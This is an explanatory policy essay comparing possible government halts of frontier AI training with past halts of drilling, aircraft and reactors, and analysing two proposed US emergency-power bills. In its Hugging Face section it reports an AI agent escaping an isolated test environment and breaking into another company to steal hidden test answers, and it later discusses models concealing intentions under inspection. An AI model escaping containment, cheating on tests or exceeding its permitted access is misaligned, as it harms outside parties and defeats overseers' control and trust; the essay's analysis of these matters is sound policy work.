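# How halting frontier AI training differs from halting a physical industry

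## What is being compared, and when does a difference matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and each model is produced by a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to be able to halt these runs, meaning to order them stopped at short notice for a fixed or open-ended period. Governments have halted oil drilling, flights, nuclear reactors, mines and factories in this way, and supporters of a halt cite those cases as evidence that a state can stop a profitable industry once it decides to.

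The usual reply to physical precedents is that AI differs in five ways, all of them real. The harm is largely a forecast, and nobody needs a licence to train a model. Part of the work is intangible and can move elsewhere. Governments tend to cite national security as a reason to continue, and a chip that has stopped training can do other work without anyone noticing. How much these differences matter depends on what someone is using a physical precedent to prove and on what would stop.

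### What goes into a training run

A model is, physically, a large file of numbers called weights, plus a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Later stages use rewards. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, software grades the attempts, and the weights shift to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

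Compute is the processing work that chips do and, loosely, the chips themselves. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a rule of thumb gives the total for the main stage of a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in a large run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 110 days to train the model, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about 11. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the larger cluster needs about 140 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

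Chips and electricity are the parts of frontier AI training that are hard to move. The data, code and weights are files, and the staff can travel. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary training run also leaves many copies, because engineers save checkpoints during training and spread the model over many chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, but these engineering facts don't depend on that position.

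Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. It takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a thousand-token answer from Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and the training run took as much computation as about 47 billion such answers. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model with the single cluster of only a few chips needed to run it. This difference is the basis of the argument for stopping at the training stage. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it, and it could never be sure that all the copies were gone. Training and inference overlap, though, because the reward stage of training consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be graded.

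### What a halt could cover

"Halting AI" can refer to several different orders. A government could stop training, a company's internal use of an unreleased model (for instance, to write code or do research), or release, whether through a paid online service or publication of the weights. It could also restrict research into better methods. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training, the release of weights and access through a programming interface as separate activities, each of which a regulator could allow or block. The one abrupt American intervention so far, the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, concerned access to finished models, not training.

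Barnett's own proposal combines some of these orders. It would ban training above a set amount of compute, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let people go on using existing models. Better methods, or algorithmic progress, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, on the estimates Barnett collects. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low estimate and in under seven months at the high one. If only large runs were banned, developers could therefore reach the same capabilities later with runs below the limit. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

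Existing law contains compute thresholds, numbers of FLOP above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold for reporting to the federal government at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, also from 2025, uses 10^26 too and counts later rounds of training towards it. The largest developers above that threshold must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By the arithmetic above, Llama 3.1 exceeds the European threshold but neither American one. None of these laws forbids crossing the threshold or requires permission first, so the reporting duties they impose fall well short of a power to stop developers.

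### The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

The United States had the power to stop offshore drilling, and used it. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010 as its crew prepared to leave a newly drilled BP well 52 miles off the Gulf coast, in almost 5,000 feet of water. Eleven workers died. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the sea floor for almost three months.

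President Obama gave the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, thirty days to report on what precautions were necessary. Within about a week, Salazar froze applications for new drilling permits. On 28 May he suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, and a notice two days later defined deepwater as anything over 500 feet. Officials then wrote individually to the operators of the 33 wells in progress. His authority came from the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which allows the suspension of any activity under a federal lease or permit where there is "a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment.

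The deepwater drilling moratorium was narrower than its reputation suggests. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a federal report, explains that it did not affect the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil or the more than 4,500 wells in shallow water. Fewer than 10,000 of the Gulf's roughly 80,000 offshore workers worked on the affected rigs. The government stopped the search for new oil but let existing wells keep producing, much as Barnett would stop the training of new models but let people use the old ones. Both approaches keep the immediate cost down. Federal officials expected the halt to reduce output by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, too little to move the oil price.

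Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June they won a preliminary injunction. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana did not dispute that Secretary Salazar could suspend drilling, but he found fault with the reasoning. Salazar's report dealt with one rig and one company, and nothing in it showed that the other 33 operations were dangerous. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The draft that outside experts had reviewed referred to exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and eight of the experts said publicly that they did not support a blanket moratorium. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered a milder option, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.

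The injunction had little practical effect. Salazar announced the same day that a new order was coming, and issued it on 12 July. The new order defined the halted rigs by their equipment instead of water depth and had a longer explanation and far more evidence behind it, but Southwick found it the same as the first "in scope and substance". The district court later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. Southwick's court reversed the contempt ruling in 2013, because the injunction was based only on the government's failure to explain itself and did not forbid a new order. No court decided whether a six-month halt of all deepwater drilling went beyond the statute.

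Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010) lists the conditions for reopening. Each operator had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly after a blowout, its chief executive had to certify compliance with the new safety rules, and inspectors would visit before drilling resumed. New permits were slow to follow.

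The first departure of a rig from the Gulf of Mexico was announced on 9 July, when the oil company Devon Energy agreed to pay $31 million to end its contract for the Ocean Endeavor, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Ocean Endeavor to leave Gulf of Mexico for work off Egypt* (2010). By 10 September, five of the 46 deepwater rigs had left. Reuters' *FACTBOX-Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (2011) lists eight that had left or were due to leave by the following June, for Egypt, Brazil, Vietnam and elsewhere. Some of these moves were due to permit delays after the halt had ended. At least one rig, the Discoverer Americas, had already returned.

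### Five conditions, and the AI case beside them

Five features of this episode made the halt possible, or at any rate much easier.

| Condition | Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Frontier AI training, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A visible harm | Eleven deaths and a spill still under way | Mostly forecast; incidents so far fall well short of the feared disaster |
| A permit to suspend | Federal leases and drilling permits | No licence needed to train |
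| A target fixed in place | Wells in the sea floor | Data centres are fixed; weights, code and staff can move |
| No strong security reason to continue | Small, delayed loss of oil | Governments often cite rivalry with other states |
| Idleness that anyone can see | A rig is either drilling or not | Halted chips can run other jobs in the same building |

The contrast was less neat than a table makes it look. Visible harm does not reliably produce a halt. At a September 2010 hearing, published by the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship (2014), Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana pointed out that an explosion had killed 29 West Virginia coal miners that April and that other coal mines had kept operating. The drilling halt had another reason besides visible harm, which was that oil was still flowing in May and the ships and equipment that might have dealt with a second blowout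 were busy with the first.

Besides giving Salazar something to suspend, the permits identified whom officials should write to and let the government slow drilling it had never ordered to stop. Landrieu counted 49 permits for new shallow-water wells in the months before the moratorium and seven in the months after it, though the order did not cover shallow water. AI has no equivalent permits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that Executive Order 14,409, the Trump administration's June 2026 order on advanced AI, expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Congress has also enacted no general power to stop AI systems.

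The fixed target was the well. The rigs could move, and at the hearing Rebecca Blank of the Commerce Department called them "incredibly mobile". But a rig that sails to Egypt can no longer cause a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, so each departure removed the risk that the order addressed, even if it hurt Louisiana. A training run that moves abroad produces the same model, so if the danger lies in what the model can do, moving the run does not reduce it. This difference seems more serious than the fact that software is easier to move than physical equipment.

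Security did come up in 2010, when Feldman cited the availability of domestic energy as a reason for the injunction. Gulf structures produced 31 percent of domestic oil, but the argument was weak, mainly because production continued. It was also easy to establish that a rig was idle. Landrieu could bring a map of the rigs' positions from the government's website, and Salazar could land on a suspended rig. The Department of the Interior reported that all the equipment there was open to inspection. Crews on idle rigs did maintenance and upgrades, which were clearly distinguishable from drilling.

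### Will, authority and enforceability

A precedent of this kind can support three separate conclusions. It can show that a government has the political will to accept the losses from a halt and the anger of those who bear them. It can show that the government has the legal authority to order a halt, meaning that the order would hold up in court. And it can show that the halt is enforceable, meaning that the government can tell whether companies are obeying and act if they are not.

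Between 22 June and 12 July 2010, the Interior Department wanted to keep deepwater drilling halted but had no order it could lawfully enforce. Drilling did not resume, even so. An industry lawyer who attended a meeting with officials on 28 June came away convinced that restarting was not worth the expense, since a second moratorium would only stop the work again. The department's plainly announced intention made up for its lack of authority. An announcement might not be enough to halt AI training for those twenty days. Restarting a rig is slow and costly, but a company can resume a training run from its last checkpoint, probably within hours or days, so the gap would be worth using.

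A difference between AI and drilling weakens the precedent only for the conclusion it bears on. Suppose someone cites the moratorium to show that Washington is willing to impose a halt that cuts spending by $1.8 billion and eliminates up to 12,000 jobs, over the objections of a whole region. Two differences weaken that argument. The Gulf had a burning rig and a spreading slick, whereas AI has forecasts, and no rival power stood to gain from an American pause in drilling. Model weights that fit on a portable drive and chips that can be reused make a halt harder to enforce, but they don't affect whether the government is willing to impose one or has the authority to do so. The absence of a licence bears mainly on authority, and somewhat on enforcement, because a regulator that issues no permits has no ready list of whom to order to stop.

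Some differences bear on two conclusions. Visible harm, for example, prompts politicians to act and also matters in court. The drilling statute required only a threat of harm, which a forecast could in principle establish, but Feldman still wanted evidence connecting that threat to each operation the government had stopped.

Objections to an AI halt often fail to separate these matters. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* replied to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. It argued that no American agency had clear authority to order a pause, that violations would be nearly impossible to detect, and that other countries would carry on regardless. The first objection still holds, according to Perez's account of the law. The second assumed that computing power is "readily accessible", which is true of computing in general but much less true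 of frontier training because, according to Barnett, most AI chips, weighted by performance, are now in relatively few large data centres. The third affects whether a country would want to stop alone, and would remain a problem even if the first two were resolved.

The three also differ in how easily they can change. Congress could create authority with a single statute, and one accident could create the will, but some obstacles to enforcement only grow. Barnett rates governments' refusal to accept international inspection as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method.

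## Can a government halt AI training before a disaster has happened?

An accident can build political support for a halt within days. The common objection to an AI halt is that AI has not had such an accident, so supporters can offer only a forecast, and governments rarely stop a profitable business because of a forecast. Aviation is a good test of this objection because its regulators have grounded aircraft on several kinds of evidence and have sometimes declined to.

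### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down in response. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling crews how to handle the fault. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

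That December the FAA's own staff estimated that about 15 more crashes would occur over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. The estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing. Even with this forecast, and after one crash had already happened, the FAA did not ground the plane, because it had decided that its instructions to pilots would keep the risk acceptable until the fix was ready.

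Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China and Indonesia grounded the plane the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's aviation agency did so on 12 March. That evening, the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Daniel Elwell, said his agency's review still gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the FAA followed a few hours later.

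None of these regulators knew why the second plane had crashed. Searchers had found the flight recorders, but nobody had read the data. The recorders reached a laboratory in Paris on 14 March, and the preliminary report, which linked the crash to the same software, came out on 4 April. China had acted because the accidents were similar. Both planes were new, were the same type, and crashed soon after take-off. The FAA waited for better satellite tracking of the flight path and for a piece of wreckage that showed how the plane had been configured. Even then, its order referred only to "the possibility of a shared cause".

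The law did not require the FAA to wait for either crash before grounding the planes. Its administrator can issue an order as soon as he or she concludes that an emergency affects air safety, and the statute sets no minimum number of deaths. The crashes pointed to one type of plane and an identifiable fault that Boeing could correct so the planes could fly again. Fewer than 400 planes had to stop flying, while the rest of the world's airliners continued. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software.

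### Halts without a disaster

A government can halt the use of a technology before anyone has died. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on an empty Boeing 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later smoke from another battery forced a 787 to land in Japan. The FAA grounded the model the same day, other regulators followed, and the planes stayed on the ground for about three months. Two near misses were enough, probably because the fault was physical and had occurred twice, and because there were only 50 aircraft to ground.

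The business closures of spring 2020 relied much more openly on forecasts. On 16 March, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked COVID-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Britain had reported 55 deaths by then, and 335 a week later, when the government told most shops to close. Almost all the harm that justified the order was still in the future. But hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed, and the forecasters could extrapolate from a rising death count. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such count, because the catastrophe would be the first of its kind.

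In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier kinds of genetic engineering at Harvard and MIT because of predicted dangers, although no experiment had hurt anyone. The universities complied, and work resumed the following year under a city ordinance. This is a precedent for halting work before a disaster, but it affected only a few laboratories and no industry's revenue, so it is weak evidence about what a national government would do to companies spending billions of dollars.

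### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI has now had at least a near miss of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could exploit known software vulnerabilities. To see the models' full abilities, the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). An agent (a program that pursues a task through many steps of its own) running on these models got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the hidden answers to the test.

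Hugging Face reported the intrusion first. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models or software, and was still checking whether the breach affected partner or customer data.

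Experts disagreed over whether the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it had not, since it did what it was asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even without malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Joshua Saxe, a former Meta security specialist, said the testing itself was normal, but the models had become capable enough for a failed test to do damage outside it.

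OpenAI said in a separate post that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard took this to mean that the company had previously lacked such monitoring, which he thought should be standard. If he is right, the episode looks more like an ordinary industrial accident, with weak containment and poor supervision, than like a machine rebellion. That makes it more useful as a trigger for government action, since a regulator can order a company to fix its containment.

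Other incidents followed. On 6 August Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in an interview published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) that advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. By 10 September CBS News (2026) was describing an Anthropic hacking incident as the fourth of its kind. The claim that AI has had no accident is therefore too broad. Autonomous systems have more than once gone beyond their limits and attacked outsiders, which is one of the things people had warned about. No reported case had consequences anywhere near those of the two 737 MAX crashes.

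### What Washington did next

Three days passed between the Ethiopian crash and the American grounding. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House introduced two bills that would let the federal government issue emergency orders to AI companies. Work on both had begun before the announcement. A text of Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act on his website is dated 13 July, eight days earlier. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, said in a statement published by Obernolte's office that he had backed the draft to develop a better bill, with advice from researchers and civil society groups. The break-in drew additional attention to both bills.

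The federal response to the break-in then slowed, and it led to no order stopping or suspending a model. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the act, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and to add language on containing models under test. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

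The FAA did not need Congress in 2019 because it already had its emergency power. After the break-in, Congress was still debating whether to create a similar power for AI. Even a much worse incident that month would probably have led to bills before any order to halt training.

### Two bills with different triggers

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would mainly require large AI companies to keep the technical means to turn a model off. Lieu said in a statement announcing the bill, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that the federal government also needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The FRONTIER Act is a broader regulatory scheme with published safety plans, reporting and outside auditors, and its emergency power is in section 8.

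| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Size of harm | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; no minimum for loss of control, concealment or resisting shutdown | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
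| What the order can stop | Running a model and access to it; training is not listed | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Duration | None stated | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Civil penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| Prison | No | Up to 10 years for wilful violations |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. It "may include" stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the system down. The phrase "may include" leaves some room for an order to stop training, though the listed actions all concern a model that is already running. The company must preserve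 the model's weights and records, and the department must check that it complies, by inspection if necessary.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would count as refused if the department did not respond within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and the bill does not specify when the order would end.

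Under the bill, the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". This is narrower than the power PYMNTS describes, following the sponsors' press release, to slow or shut down a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm. When writing the rules on what equipment companies must have, the Secretary must also consider graduated controls that apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but such a risk alone would not support an emergency order.

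Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) relies on a forecast of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the threshold, and the risk becomes imminent when it is "present or impending". The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model might give help that is not publicly available with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

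The Commerce Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem first, unless there was no time. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have thirty days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The Secretary must withdraw an order once the risk has passed.

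Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional questions, so a company might wait 45 days for judicial review. In 2010, by contrast, the companies that served the drilling rigs won an injunction against the drilling moratorium 25 days after it began.

Section 8 mentions "development", so it is the only one of the two powers clearly aimed at training. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and it applies to models made available or used in commerce. A developer halfway through its first run above that size could argue that no such model exists yet. However, the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated" such training. A court would probably read the two definitions together, but adding a sentence to the bill would settle the question.

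A developer that defied a provisional order for all 45 days could be fined up to $450 million for a single continuing violation. The largest developers under the bill are companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the fine would be less than 5 percent of that spending. Executives would probably care more about the threat of prison and about a court order, which the Attorney General could get without proving irreparable harm.

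The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms. Another law could authorise such a restriction only by referring expressly to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so if Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could challenge a shutdown order based wholly or in substantial part on the risk of an imminent catastrophe.

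### Would the Hugging Face break-in have met either test?

If both bills had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would have been a covered entity under the Kill Switch Act, because it sells access to its models and earns far more from them than the required $500 million a year. The two models would very likely have been covered too. A system is covered, whether or not it is on the market, if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, which is a low threshold for a leading model in 2026.

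The break-in would fall far short of the damage test, because nobody died and a few credentials and datasets are not worth $100 million. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face disclosed anything to suggest that the agent resisted a shutdown. That leaves the "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Under the bill, the argument between Woodward and Hobbhahn becomes a legal one. If the AI's goal was to solve the test, OpenAI had set that goal and only the method was wrong, but if its goal was to get into another company's servers and take the answers, nobody at OpenAI wanted that. The bill's examples of lost control include a system altering safety restrictions without permission, which perhaps favours Hobbhahn's reading.

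The harder problem is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as structured testing "in a controlled environment", among other conditions. An agent that has escaped onto another company's servers is not in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the red-teaming ended when the agent escaped.

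OpenAI could instead argue that it was doing "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, then presumably some structured testing happens outside one, and running a model against a benchmark sounds like structured testing. The government's best reply is that breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the test, regardless of what led to it. That seems like common sense, but a judge could rule either way.

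This gap is awkward because the bill's sponsor cites hacks like this one as the reason to hurry. CISA could not easily close it. Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which security incidents the bill covers, but the text on Lieu's website lets the agency update only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology. Congress could close the gap by ending the exclusion once a model's actions reach systems outside the test.

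The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not exclude testing, and it includes this type of conduct, listing both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The actual damage was far smaller, but section 8 does not require the damage to have already happened.

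One could argue that models that would break into a company for test answers might also break into a hospital or a payment network. OpenAI would answer that the test was over, that monitoring had improved, and that nothing worse was impending. This looks like a strong defence against a final order. A provisional order is easier to imagine, especially in the first days, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell how far the agent had got. The government's position would then be close to the FAA's on 13 March 2019, when the FAA acted on a possible shared cause before it had proof. The order could have suspended work on the unreleased model for up to 45 days. It would not have stopped Anthropic or Google from training their own models, just as grounding the 737 MAX did not ground Airbus's planes.

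### The case for not waiting, and the reply

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main argument for acting early. Societies have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. Aviation is perhaps the best example, since each crash leads to changes that make the next one less likely. This works only if someone survives to make the changes. If an AI system could kill or permanently disempower humanity, a rule that allows a halt only after an accident would not protect against that outcome.

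A milder version of the argument is that an accident short of extinction could leave a government less able to respond than it was before, for instance because copies of a dangerous model had spread too widely to recall. Barnett makes this kind of argument about points of no return.

One reply is that smaller accidents will come first and give enough warning. The events of summer 2026 partly support this, because several AI systems got out of control in ways that people noticed and survived, and the companies disclosed the incidents. They gave doubters evidence that this could happen, which no forecast had done. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. After the Lion Air crash, regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying until a second one crashed.

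AI accidents also may not grow gradually in size. Unlike a faulty sensor, a sufficiently capable model might behave better under inspection, if it can tell when it is being tested and has some aim that good behaviour in tests would serve. Its record would then look clean until it had a significant opportunity to pursue that aim. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model that conceals its capabilities or intentions from a monitoring system has caused a covered incident even if nobody is hurt, but such concealment is hard to detect.

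Opponents of such a halt argue that forecasts of extinction are too contested to justify stopping a lawful industry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Estimates of asteroid impacts rest on a record of past impacts, and some other forecasts rest on well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor said forecasts of extinction by AI have neither basis, so the numbers are guesses whose precision is misleading.

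Published estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a century. The mean was about 14 percent because a minority gave very high figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) put it at 0.38 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent within three decades. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has put it below 0.01 percent, less than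 a thousandth of Hinton's estimate.

Taken at face value, even a low estimate, such as a 0.38 percent chance of killing 8 billion people, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and governments have closed industries for far less. Critics answer that multiplying an enormous number by an unreliable probability gives an unreliable result, and that the same arithmetic could justify banning almost anything. They add that a halt would also harm people if it delayed useful medicines.

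The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. These short-range misses are a reason to trust the lower estimates of AI capability less, but they are little evidence about whether capable systems will kill people.

Whether uncertainty on this scale justifies a halt depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so a serious doubt about the 737 MAX was enough to take it out of service in March 2019. No regulator would certify a new aircraft if the same 5 percent estimate applied to it. AI companies need no permission to train, so a government that wants to stop them has to make the case for a halt.

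How much a government has to prove also depends on how much it wants to stop. A 45-day order against one model needs evidence about that model, such as a failed test, an auditor's report or a break-in like the one in July, but it does not require settling the probability of extinction. A general halt to frontier training would also stop companies whose models have shown no problems, and incidents at one laboratory cannot justify that alone. Judge Feldman made the same objection to halting the 33 rigs in 2010. Supporters of a general halt have to show that the danger comes from the way all frontier models are developing, and that case still rests mainly on forecasts.

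## What can a government suspend when training needs no licence?

A company must get a licence before it can run a reactor, fly passengers or sell a new drug, and the regulator that granted the licence can usually suspend it. Training a frontier AI model requires no licence, so officials who want to stop it have to find another legal power, and in the United States in December 2026 there isn't an obvious one.

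### What a licence gives a government

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe three American licensing systems that Congress could copy for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, the factory that builds it. The Food and Drug Administration lets a drug developer move one stage at a time from laboratory work to human trials to sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor and permission to run it. The nuclear system is probably the closest fit for AI, with training corresponding to building the reactor and inference to running it.

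Licence applications give the regulator a record of who is operating, where, and with what equipment. The Interior Department had such a record in 2010, but a government that wanted to halt AI training now would have to work out who was training what from company announcements, chip sales and electricity use. Licence holders also have to admit inspectors, so officials know the site before anything goes wrong there. Licences come with conditions, and if an operator breaches one, the regulator can act without proving that a disaster is close.

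The biggest advantage of licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the operator. A regulator with serious doubts can suspend the licence until the operator answers them, as with the 737 MAX. Without a licence, the government has to show that the company has broken a law or created a danger that a statute covers.

A government can order a halt even when there is no licence to suspend. Most of the shops that closed in spring 2020 had no special permit and closed under public health laws that applied to everyone. Congress could likewise let an agency stop training that it had never licensed, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would. Officials would then have the legal authority, but they would still lack the inspectors and most of the register.

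### Germany's reactor moratorium

German courts found a halt to reactor operation unlawful even though the country had licensed reactors, experienced inspectors and a statute that allowed suspension. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Nothing had gone wrong at the German plants, but within four days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had decided to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of the whole fleet. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already out of service and stayed shut.

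German states supervise the reactors on their territory, so state ministries had to issue the orders. They relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a supervisor temporarily stop a plant that breaches the law or its licence, or whose radiation could endanger life, health or property. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2011), noted that the government's first statements left it unclear whether the government meant to use this power or to suspend a recent law extending the reactors' lives, which it could not do without parliament. The Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, thought the orders were probably unlawful. It argued that even if a suspicion of danger was enough, the suspicion had to rest on an assessment of each plant, and nobody had made one for any of the seven.

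The operators complied, but RWE, which ran the two Biblis reactors in the state of Hesse, sued. It stood to lose up to €1 million a day, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hesse's higher administrative court ruled the Biblis orders unlawful on 27 February 2013, and the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the state's appeals the following January. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reports that officials had neither consulted the operator nor referred to independent advice on plant safety. Judge Feldman had made a similar criticism of the drilling moratorium nine months before the German orders.

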